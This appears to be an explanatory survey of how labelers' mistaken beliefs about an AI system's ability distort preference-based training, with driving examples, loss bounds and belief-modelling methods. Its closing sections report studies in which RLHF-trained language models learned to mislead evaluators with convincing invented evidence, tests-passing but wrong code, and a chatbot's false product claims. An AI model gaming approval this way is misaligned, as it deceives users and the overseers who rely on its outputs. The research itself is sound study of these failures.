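Suppose a self-driving car can take a mountain pass, a valley road or a road through town. The pass is icy half the time, and the car's cameras cannot detect ice. A perfect driver would go fast on a clear pass, for a return of 10, and slowly on ice, for a return of 4, which averages 7. The best the car can learn is to always go slowly on the pass, which gives 6 when it is clear and 4 when it is icy, an average of 5. At present the car always goes fast there, which gives 10 when the pass is clear and −30 when it is icy, an average of −10. The valley road has junctions that the car handles badly now but can learn to handle well. The town road is slow and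 easy.

| Road | Perfect driving | Present driving | Best driving the car can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain pass | 7 | −10 | 5 |
| Valley | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Town | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Labelers who expect perfect driving choose the pass, and the trained car gets 5. Labelers who expect the car to keep driving as it does now choose the town road, and the trained car gets 3. Only those who expect the best driving the car can learn choose the valley, where it gets 6.

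### When to expect perfection

If labels are unlimited and noise-free and the system is able to behave perfectly, labelers should assume that it will. They will then prefer the best action in every state, and with enough labels, the system learns to take it. The system ends up behaving perfectly, as the labelers assumed, so no other assumption could lead to a better system.

The regret model of Knox and colleagues describes labelers who expect perfection. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that a training algorithm can treat their labels as if they reflected partial return. The algorithm then learns each action's advantage under the ideal policy instead of the true reward, but maximizing this advantage still produces an optimal policy, because every action except the best ones has a negative advantage.

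The argument fails for the car that can't see ice, because no number of labels will teach it to drive the pass perfectly. It also fails for a car that could learn the pass but gets too few labels. Noise can leave a trained system making mistakes that the labelers assumed it would never make. But noise can also make labelers' overconfidence in the system useful, as with the labelers who chose the right action more consistently when they expected the system to always win.

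### When to expect more of the same

Judging by present behaviour works best when training moves in small steps. *SP3O* proves that such labels can move training in the direction of the gradient, the small change to a policy that raises its return fastest. If labelers estimate the future correctly and watch the same policy that training is about to change, the gradient calculated from segments is the true gradient multiplied by a constant. This works because a system that changes one decision slightly will still make nearly all its later decisions as before.

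Larger changes are riskier. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied a system that follows a new policy for a share *k* of its decisions and the old policy for the rest. *G* is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, judged by how the old policy behaves and averaged over the states it visits. *M* is the largest size, positive or negative, that the new policy's expected advantage reaches in any one state. The improvement is at least

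(k / (1 − γ)) × (G − 2kγM / (1 − γ(1 − k)))

Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, *G* is 0.01 and *M* is 0.03. Following the new policy for 1 per cent of decisions guarantees an improvement of about 0.0005, but switching to it completely could lower the value by as much as 0.44. Labels based on present behaviour therefore suit developers who keep collecting new labels better than those who collect one batch and train on it for a long time.

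A system's present behaviour can also give labelers very little basis for choosing between actions. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. For a row of length 50, a system that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. A labeler who expects the system to keep acting at random has almost no reason to prefer a step towards the goal, because the system will almost certainly wander back, while one who expects it to learn can prefer that step immediately.

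If the clips come from several stages of training, "present behaviour" has no single meaning. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) deals with this by recording which policy produced each clip, but still treats the optimal policy as the basis for consistent preferences.

### A belief defined by its result

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the belief B that maximizes J(π_B), where π_B is the policy that training produces if labelers hold B, and J is a policy's expected return.

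More than one belief about the AI's ability can turn out to be accurate, and some accurate beliefs lead to better results than others. On the cliff road, labelers who expect one fall in ten drives and labelers who expect one in 100 can both end up right, because only the second group's labels let the car practise there. With the returns used earlier, the practised car gets 6.92 and the other gets 4, so only the second belief is ideal. An inaccurate belief can also give the best result, as it did at one noise level in the gridworld.

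This definition also accounts for every limit on training, including scarce labels, a weak learning method or poor cameras, because they all affect π_B. A sensible guess is that labelers should expect the best behaviour the system can reach, but the ideal belief may differ from this if labels are noisy.

The ideal belief is a reference point for measuring labelers' mistakes, and nobody is expected to calculate it. Developers would have to train a system under every possible belief and score each resulting system by its true return, and if they could do that, they would have little need for labelers. If several beliefs tie for the best result, Dandekar and colleagues measure a labeler's distance from the nearest one.

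### The limit on the loss

The *agent-labeler disagreement*, ε, is the gap at a given state and action between the value a labeler assigns and the value under the ideal belief. If a labeler has one such value wrong, the theorem limits the resulting loss:

return lost ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

The loss is measured against the system that ideal labels would have produced. For a disagreement of 0.3, the loss is at most 3 with a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 30 with a discount factor of 0.99.

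The proof needs a discount factor below 1 and a trained system that takes the action its labelers value most in every state. This requires plentiful, noiseless labels and a system capable of following them. The car that can't see ice doesn't meet this condition if its labels call for different speeds on ice and on clear road. For a system that does, the proof has three steps:

1. Take a state where the mistaken system and the ideal one choose differently. The labeler thinks the mistaken system's action is at least as good. Only one of the two values is wrong, and only by ε, so the ideal system's action can be better by at most ε.
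2. Start with a system that always follows the ideal policy. Replace its first decision with the one the mistaken system would make, then its first two decisions, and so on. Each replacement costs at most ε at the moment of the decision.
3. Discount these costs and add them up. The total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ). With the numbers above, this is 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + …, or 3.

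The second step is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved. The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* derive it by this kind of step-by-step replacement.

A loss of 3 is possible only if the mistake comes up at every step. Dandekar and colleagues therefore also give a version of the bound that weights the disagreement in each state by that state's share of all the steps taken by the system trained on the mistaken labels, with later steps counting for less. If a state's share is 5 per cent, a disagreement of 0.3 there can cause a loss of at most 0.05 × 3, or 0.15. A fork that the car meets only at the start of a trip has a share of 10 per cent at this discount factor, so a mistake there can cause a loss of at most 0.3.

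States that the mistaken system never enters don't count toward the harm from a wrong assumption. If the system avoids the cliff road, the labelers' errors about driving there matter only at the fork, where those errors made it turn away.

Dandekar and colleagues extend the theorem to noisy labels as well. The same three steps show how noise adds to the loss. Let κ be the most value that noise makes the system give up in any state, judged by the labeler's own belief. Compared with an ideal system trained without noise, the loss is then at most

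(ε + κ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose there are two actions, the inverse temperature is 2 as before, and the system copies the proportions in its labels. Then κ is at most about 0.14. With a disagreement of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on the loss rises from 3 to about 4.4. Even with no disagreement, noise could cause a loss of up to 1.4. If the system follows the majority instead, this extra loss disappears with enough labels.

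### Whose values does the proof use?

Two steps in the argument can fail. The tests below, which are not from the paper, use numbers chosen to show each weakness clearly.

The theorem measures disagreement against the values that the ideal belief assigns. The lemma uses the true values of the ideal policy, which is the policy that results from training on ideal labels. The two sets of values match if the ideal belief is accurate, but a belief counts as ideal if it gives the best training result, even if it is inaccurate.

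In the safe-or-risky example, if the discount factor is 0.5 and the system wins 90 per cent of the time after the risky action, that action is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, because the outcome comes one step later. The safe action is worth 0. Labelers who expect the system to win 40 per cent of the time value the risky action at −0.1 and choose the safe one, which is actually worth 0.4 less.

If the system follows the majority, any belief that it wins more than half the time leads to the risky action, so all these beliefs are ideal. The one nearest to the labelers' belief is just above 50 per cent, which makes the risky action worth barely more than 0. The disagreement is therefore only about 0.1, and the theorem limits the loss to 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, but the actual loss is twice that.

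The theorem holds if we compare the labelers' belief with the accurate belief of 90 per cent. The disagreement is then 0.5 and the limit is 1, well above the actual loss. More generally, the ideal belief used for the comparison must give the true values of the ideal policy, except that it may add the same amount to the value of every action in a state. If its values can be wrong by up to η, the limit becomes (ε + 2η) / (1 − γ).

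### When several values are wrong

Labelers will seldom get just one value wrong, because a low opinion of a car's driving affects how they value every difficult road. Dandekar and colleagues cover this case with a corollary that replaces ε with the largest disagreement.

A single decision with a discount factor of 0 shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the true values of two actions are 1 and 0, but the labeler believes they are 0.49 and 0.50. The labeler picks the worse action, for a loss of 1. The largest error is 0.51, so under the corollary the loss should be at most 0.51. The corollary fails because the labeler undervalues one action and overvalues the other, and the two errors add up.

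At a discount factor of 0, later behaviour doesn't count, so this test leaves out most of what a capability belief covers. The problem remains at a discount factor of 0.1. Suppose each action leads to a different task, and success at either task earns 10 points on the next step. The system always succeeds at the first task and always fails at the second, but the labeler gives it a 49 per cent chance at the first and a 50 per cent chance at the second. The true and believed values are the same as before. The corollary now allows a loss of at most 0.57, but the labeler's choice still loses 1.

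Doubling the limit repairs it. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that a system choosing actions by values that are wrong by at most ε loses no more than

2ε / (1 − γ)

This gives 1.02 in the test with a discount factor of 0 and 1.13 in the other, both above the actual loss of 1. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* attribute the factor of two to the same pair of errors, because their proof allows one error for the action the system should have taken and one for the action it took. For a disagreement of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, the factor of two raises the limit from 3 to 6.

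Singh and Yee compare the system with an optimal one, but a limited system's ideal policy is often not optimal. The factor of two still applies, because the proof's three steps don't require the ideal policy to be optimal. Kakade and Langford likewise cite a guarantee that applies to any policy. Its bound is 2γε / (1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the value of a state. The extra γ appears because these errors concern only what happens after the action, so they are discounted once before they affect the choice.

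The original theorem for a single mistake also passes the second test. If the true values are 1 and 0 and the labeler misjudges only one of them, the error must be at least 1 to reverse the choice.

### How useful is the limit?

The corrected limit on the loss is often too high to be informative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10, so a limit of 10 rules nothing out. The limit reaches 10 once the largest disagreement is 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates that at a discount factor of 0.99, a 1 per cent error in the value of states allows an error of up to 198 per cent in the value of the policy. The actual loss may be far smaller, and it is zero if the labeler's errors don't change which action looks best.

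Singh and Yee warn that a small loss of return can also mean complete failure when a task's only aim is to reach a goal. If the goal is worth 1 point and lies ten steps away, and the discount factor is 0.5, its value at the start is about 0.001, so a system that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

Finally, developers can't calculate the limit without knowing how wrong the labelers' values are. For a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, Singh and Yee suggest updating the estimated values once with the known rewards and seeing how much they change. Developers who train on preferences have no known rewards. They could use the learned reward instead, but it may contain the labelers' mistake unless the algorithm has learned reward and belief separately.

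## Can the training method correct for labelers' mistaken beliefs?

Training can correct for some mistaken beliefs by itself, because practising on a learned reward shows what the system can and can't do. Other mistakes become part of the reward, and practice can't reveal them. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate what labelers want from what they expect, but each depends on an assumption about labelers or on information that ordinary labels don't contain.

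### Why not leave ability to the training?

There is a good case against asking labelers to think about ability at all. They could say only what they value, such as arriving sooner and not falling off a cliff, and reinforcement learning would find the behavior that best suits the AI's actual ability, without anyone having to predict that ability. Suppose the learned reward matches the points used earlier for the two roads. A car that falls once in ten cliff drives tries both roads, scores worse on the cliff road and settles on the long one. If its driving improves to one fall in 100, the cliff road becomes the better choice and further training switches the car to that road.

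To correct for labelers' mistaken beliefs, the training method needs labelers to judge only the rewards in each clip, and it needs some clips that show a fall so that the reward model learns how bad a fall is. The system must also practise using the learned reward. Contrastive preference learning, the method used in the gridworld experiment, skips this practice, so nothing in the training would reveal that the car keeps going over the edge.

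Labelers probably look beyond the clip, as the driving study and the delivery game suggest. Even then, the system can sometimes undo their mistakes by practising on the reward their judgements produce. Suppose labelers expect the system in the safe-or-risky example to win 90 per cent of the time, when it wins 40 per cent. They judge by advantage, and the algorithm treats their judgements as rewards. The risky action gets 0.8 points before the outcome. If the clips also show the next step, a win adds 0.2 and a loss subtracts 1.8, so the totals match the true values. A system that practises on this reward averages −0.2 from the risky action and learns to play safe.

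Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this, extending earlier work by Knox and colleagues. If labelers are right about how the world works, advantages under any policy rank the system's options in the same order as the true rewards do. Labelers can therefore be wrong about what the system will do later without spoiling the reward. However, the proof assumes unlimited labels covering the later steps. If every clip stops after the risky action, the reward includes the 0.8 points of advance credit with nothing to cancel it.

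The correction also fails if labelers are wrong about the world. Suppose the result depends on luck, such as whether the car's tyres grip on an icy bend. Labelers think the tyres grip 90 per cent of the time, but the real figure is 40 per cent. A labeler who judges only the decision gives the same score whether the car grips or slides, so the reward doesn't reflect how often the car actually slides.

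| | Taking the risk | Win | Loss | Average if 40% are wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Learned, result depends on the system's next decision | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Learned, result depends on luck | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the system takes the risk every time, which is a success under the learned reward. This case is extreme, since few real labelers would be indifferent between a car that grips and one that slides.

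A labeler who misjudges a car's ability may be wrong about its decisions, such as whether it will brake too late, or about the world it drives in, which includes its worn tyres. Dandekar and colleagues point out that even the system's decisions can be a risk for the labeler, because the system controls its later actions but a label influences only what it does in the state shown.

### Two labelers, one set of labels

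A training method could try to estimate labelers' expectations and remove their effect. This is difficult because, as the safe-or-risky example showed, low confidence in the system and a strong dislike of losing can produce identical labels.

Call the two labelers in that example Carla, who expects the system to win 40 per cent of the time and counts a loss as 1 point, and Dev, who expects 90 per cent but counts a loss as 11. Both value the risky action at −0.2 and choose it 40 per cent of the time. So would many other labelers:

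| Expected chance of winning | Cost of a loss | Share of risky labels | Real value of the risk if the system wins 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Carla) | 1 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 40% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 3 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 90% (Dev) | 11 | 40% | −0.2 |
| 99% | 119 | 40% | −11 |

If the system really wins 90 per cent of the time, it should take the risk for Carla and avoid it for Dev. A million more labels of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the 40 per cent but would not show which row is right.

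Carla and Dev can be told apart using clips that show the result. Both pick a winning clip over the safe one 88 per cent of the time. But Carla picks a losing clip over the safe one 12 per cent of the time, and Dev almost never does.

### Learning goals and expectations together

Marklund and Van Roy's method uses this difference. It fits the labels with both a reward for each step shown and the value the labeler attaches to the state where the clip stops. In the example, the short clips imply that both labelers value that state at −0.2, and the longer ones imply that the penalty for a loss is 1 for Carla and 11 for Dev. Training then uses the rewards and ignores the value estimates, so the labelers' expectations do no harm.

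The method assumes that a reward function can express labelers' goals, that labelers prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that they always imagine the future in the same way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under these assumptions, any combination of rewards and values that fits all the choices ranks possible futures as the labeler would, even if the labeler's predictions are badly wrong. The clips must show outcomes as well as actions, so that labelers can tell to some extent whether their goals are being met.

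They tested the method with two simulated labelers on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed that the grid wraps around, like the labeler in the treasure example. The method recovered the same reward from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. The method learned more slowly when the labelers' expectations influenced their choices more strongly. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the expectations cancelled out.

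It is unclear whether people judge clips this way. Labelers would have to ignore the quality of the driving and compare only the cars' prospects. In the earlier example, they would have to prefer the car circling the block a minute from its destination to the one driving steadily from further away. Marklund and Van Roy show that if labelers instead judge the quality of decisions and misunderstand the world, their method also learns a false reward. They suggest adding a term for the state where each clip starts, which would account for some of those labels. The method also assumes that the future a labeler imagines stays the same, which would be false if the labeler's opinion of the system changed during training.

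### Inferring what people believe about a robot

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) addresses mistaken beliefs about a machine's abilities. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for skipping the living room, although skipping it was right. A standard algorithm could infer that the owner cares a great deal about the living room and send the robot in.

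Their method learns from ratings of single runs and infers the owner's goals and beliefs together. It assumes that people work out how the robot should best behave, given what they believe about it, then rate a run by how well it matches that behaviour. The expected rating is the maximum rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the imagined behaviour gives to each action in the run. If the maximum is 10 and a run has three actions, each with probability 0.9, the expected rating is 9. If one of those probabilities is 0.1, the expected rating falls to 4.3.

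Many combinations of goals and beliefs could explain a set of ratings, so the method needs further restrictions. Gong and Zhang assume that the algorithm knows how the robot really works and that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, and they set prior probabilities for different goals and beliefs. They tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with simulated people who, for example, confused the robot's "up" and "down" commands, and in a study where a robot's appearance misled people about what it could do. They report that their method recovered the true preferences better than the alternatives, and that methods that ignored the false beliefs could infer the opposite of what people wanted.

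Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to learn people's beliefs from tasks where their goals are already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, watched people act instead of asking for ratings. They assumed that an apparently bad action would make sense if the world worked as the person thinks it does. Their algorithm first infers those beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then uses them to infer what the person wants in a new task. They found that learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult when the rewards were also unknown.

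Knowing the rewards isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs if there is only one task. If someone is steering towards a target, for example, almost any behaviour would fit a belief that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks. They also limited the algorithm to inferring beliefs in which people expect only results that some real action could produce. In simulations, a standard method learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs, but not when it assumed that people understood the world correctly. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The researchers used these beliefs to work out where players meant to go and help them get there.

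Developers could try something similar with labels. If they told Carla and Dev that a loss subtracts exactly 1 point and both accepted this, Carla would still choose the risky clip 40 per cent of the time, but Dev would choose it 83 per cent of the time. This would reveal their different expectations, which the algorithm could use to interpret labels where the penalty for a loss is unknown. But Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay fixed, which is a better fit for someone practiced with a machine than for someone labeling a system that changes every hour.

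Later work from Zhang's group suggests that the problem extends beyond these examples. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report that people's feedback can reflect misunderstandings of how an environment works, and that standard methods can wrongly treat these misunderstandings as preferences.

### Recording who was driving

An algorithm can also misinterpret labels from people whose beliefs are correct. Suppose a robot can go through either of two doors, and the left door is better for a skilled policy but the right door is better for a clumsy one. If the clips come from both policies, the labels seem to conflict. An algorithm that assumes every clip shows the skilled policy can only attribute the conflict to chance.

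*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* avoids this by recording which policy produced each clip. It scores an action by the reward that policy would go on to get, minus the reward the best policy could have gotten from the same state. This assumes that developers know the policy, which is realistic for clips from their own training run but often not for old data. For old data, the researchers tried treating each clip as if its policy always took the actions shown. This worked almost as well when the clips came from similar policies, but much less well when they came from different ones.

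They tested the method on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, using clips from policies that succeeded 20 or 50 per cent of the time. With one comparison per clip, the method averaged 66 per cent success, compared with 40 per cent for contrastive preference learning, which doesn't use the record. A larger system that learns a separate reward model averaged 58 per cent but did better on three of the six tasks.

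The labels in these tests came from software that estimated each clip's regret, so the tests provide little evidence about mistaken labelers. The record identifies the policy that made the clip but not the policy the labeler had in mind. If the two differ, an accurate record can make the algorithm's estimates worse. Suppose labelers expect the system to win 90 per cent of the time and so value the risky action at 0.8. An algorithm that is given the true figure of 40 per cent, and is built on the assumption that labelers use it too, solves 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (value of a loss) = 0.8. The result is that labelers appear to value a loss at +0.67 points, two-thirds as much as a win.

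### When labelers misjudge what happened

The same approach can apply to beliefs about what the system has already done. Lang, Foote and colleagues showed in small theoretical examples that when a labeler sees only part of the events, an algorithm can learn more from the labeler's feedback if it has a model of what the labeler believes about the rest. They represented this belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider this unrealistic and instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If a labeler praises a hand that only appears to hold the ball, an algorithm that accounts for the mistake can reward real grasping.

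In their model, a labeler's score for a run is the sum, over all features, of how much they value the feature times how strongly they believe it was present. Suppose Carla sees a clean log from an assistant's software installation, believes with strength 0.9 that the installation worked, and gives the run a 9. She might value a working installation at 10 points and a clean log at nothing, or a clean log at 9 and a working installation at nothing. More runs with clean logs won't show which is right. But suppose another log shows an error, and Carla believes with strength 0.5 that the installation worked anyway and gives that run a 5. Both scores fit only if she values the working installation and not the clean log. The algorithm can then reward installations that work, whatever their logs look like.

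Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the labeler's beliefs about the available observations together cover every mix of features that can occur. However, the algorithm must know which features the labeler uses, how strongly they believe each one is present, and which were really present. Nobody can specify all this exactly, but they show that a more flexible model can replace the true model of the labeler if it can represent all the same values and judgements and meets the coverage condition. They suggest building such a model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, because its internal concepts might translate into human ones. Their work is theoretical, and they call the suggestion preliminary.

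A clip that stops early also shows only part of a longer run, so researchers could use the same mathematics to treat "the car gets home safely" as a feature that labelers believe is present without seeing it. Researchers would still have to find out how strongly labelers believe it.

### How wrong can the model of the labeler be?

All these methods use a simplified model of how people judge or act, which will never be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied how much errors in this model distort the inferred reward. It used demonstrations, in which people perform a task themselves, rather than comparisons.

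In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for any task with continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal, and any record of what someone did. The squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half the largest possible, however small the difference between the person and the model. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at exactly the recorded actions. If the record contains a pedal pressed 31.7 per cent of the way down, a narrow spike in probability at that point hardly changes the person's behaviour overall but can change which reward best explains the record. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

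They also prove a more encouraging result for behaviour that responds smoothly to rewards. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount *c*, as the reward changes. This rules out someone who likes an option less as its reward starts to rise and then more as it rises further. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

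(2 / c) × D

where D is the average difference between the person's real and assumed behaviour, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The limit is linear in D, but it applies to the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting D to a quarter.

For mistaken beliefs about how the world works, D is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)², multiplied by the largest error in the believed probabilities. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 point and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the multiplier is 800. Misjudging a single risk by 5 percentage points counts as an error of 0.1, because the probability of the other outcome is also off by 5 points. The limit on D is then 80, which is far too high to be a useful guarantee.

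The errors in their experiments were much milder. In grids where 30 per cent of moves went astray, simulated people underestimated this risk, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with D. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model became more like these players. The only unknown part of the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers assumed that it could be uniquely identified with the right model of the players.

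Comparisons can be much more sensitive to errors in developers' estimates of labelers' beliefs when labelers are confident. Suppose again that 40 per cent of labels favour the risky action, and developers underestimate labelers' expected chance of winning by one percentage point. If labelers actually expect a 40 per cent chance of winning, the inferred penalty for a loss falls from 1 to 0.97. If they expect 90 per cent, it falls from 11 to 9.9, and if they expect 99 per cent, it falls by about half, from 119 to 59. The wrong penalties fit the labels as well as the right ones, so developers would get no warning of the error.

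## Does the problem arise in training language models?

The problem can arise in training language models, but less often than with cars and robots, because a labeler who compares two complete answers has no later behaviour to predict. Beliefs about ability matter more when the labeler cannot check an answer, when the answer is one turn of a conversation, or when the model acts over many steps. No published experiment seems to have changed labelers' beliefs about a language model and measured whether their labels changed, although a limited search could have missed one. Dandekar and colleagues studied people's beliefs only about a car. The evidence on language models is therefore indirect, and much of it can be explained by things other than beliefs about ability.

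### Complete answers and unfinished work

Suppose a labeler compares two summaries of a short article and has time to read all three texts. Nothing happens after the summaries end, so under the belief-based model the label should depend only on which summary is better, regardless of how capable the labeler thinks the language model is.

This changes if the labeler can't check the work. Suppose a labeler who reads no Japanese compares two translations of a Japanese contract. One is complete, and the other marks a clause as uncertain. The complete translation is better if the model got that clause right, but the labeler can only guess whether it did from a general impression of how well the model knows Japanese.

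In a conversation, the value of a reply can depend on what the model does next. If a user asks when the football season starts, the model could give the date for American football or ask which kind of football the user means. Asking is worthwhile only if the model can then give the right date.

The closest parallel to the cliff road is a model that acts as an agent. Suppose an agent finds damaged records in a company's database. One plan is to repair them itself in 20 steps, and the other is to ask an administrator for help. Compared with asking, a successful repair saves 4 hours of staff time and a failed one adds 36, so the repair is worth attempting only if it has a better than 90 per cent chance of success. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will succeed 82 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it will succeed just over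 90 per cent of the time. The right label therefore depends on whether the agent makes a mistake once in 100 steps or once in 200, which the labeler can't learn by reading the plan.

Software can sometimes replace this guess with a measurement. Kim and colleagues describe a common way to label the steps of a mathematical solution. The model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label reflects how often it reaches the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score depends on the ability of the model that made the attempts, so it goes out of date as training improves the model. The method also requires a task that the model can safely repeat and software can check, which rules out repairs to a live database.

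### Asking before answering

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that language models rarely ask what a user means because labelers usually judge only the next reply. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, even if the answer assumes the wrong meaning. Zhang and colleagues propose that labelers answer the model's question and see its next reply before choosing.

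They tested this idea with software that answered each clarifying question on behalf of simulated users who meant different things. A question scored higher if more of these users then got the answer they wanted. The table compares models trained on these labels with models trained on the scores of an existing reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the models' answers matched the answers users expected.

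| Model | Before preference training | Trained on scores for single replies | Trained on labels given after the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels given after the next reply worked better for all three models. But the comparison favours these labels, because the software that assigned them had access to the correct answers and the general reward model did not. The experiment also doesn't show why real labelers might undervalue clarifying questions. They might doubt that the model will use the reply well, or never think about the next turn.

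In these tests, one model asked the clarifying questions and another answered after the user replied. When the researchers merged the two models, the F1 scores fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points. The merged model may have asked worse questions, used the replies less well, or both. If it used the replies less well, some questions that were worth asking with separate models were no longer worth asking. The correct label for a clarifying question therefore depends on the system that uses the reply.

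### Training on human approval

The best-known evidence that labelers' mistakes affect language models comes from cases where labelers misjudged answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

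For the question task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

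The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They approved more of the models' output after the models were trained, but its correctness barely improved. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

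| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up making more wrong judgements than they would have by guessing at random. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass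 the evaluators' own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. Before training, the model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

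The experiment doesn't show that people misjudged the models' ability. Evaluators did not know which version had written an output, so they had no reason to start with a higher opinion of the trained one. They made more mistakes because the outputs themselves had changed. Lang and Forré likewise cite the study as a case of false beliefs about what an AI system has done.

### Judging advice before the outcome

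Labelers may also have to predict what will happen when someone follows the model's advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot that had more information about the products than the customer did. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after they had simulated the customer's purchase and its result.

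When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the actual benefit to customers fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. The researchers then tested both versions of a chatbot with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Result for real users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the simulated outcome |
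|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The customers' mistake resembles a wrong belief about an AI's ability because they gave their rating before the part that mattered. But they were wrong about the product, not about how well the chatbot would perform later.

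*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of the trained model's responses the highest rating, but the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading half-truths in a shopping test.

### How trust could affect labels

An evaluator's trust in a model's general ability could lead them to misjudge a particular answer. Suppose a model gives a convincing argument for 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. An evaluator who expects the model to be right half the time should give a convincing answer a 67 per cent chance of being right, while one who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time should give the same answer an 89 per cent chance.

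If training makes wrong answers as convincing as right ones, a convincing argument is no longer evidence that an answer is right, and the evaluators should return to their original estimates of 50 and 80 per cent. If they don't notice the change, they will stay at 67 and 89 per cent. If the model is right half the time, the more trusting evaluator's estimate is then 39 percentage points too high, partly because of the argument and partly because the evaluator overrated the model from the start.

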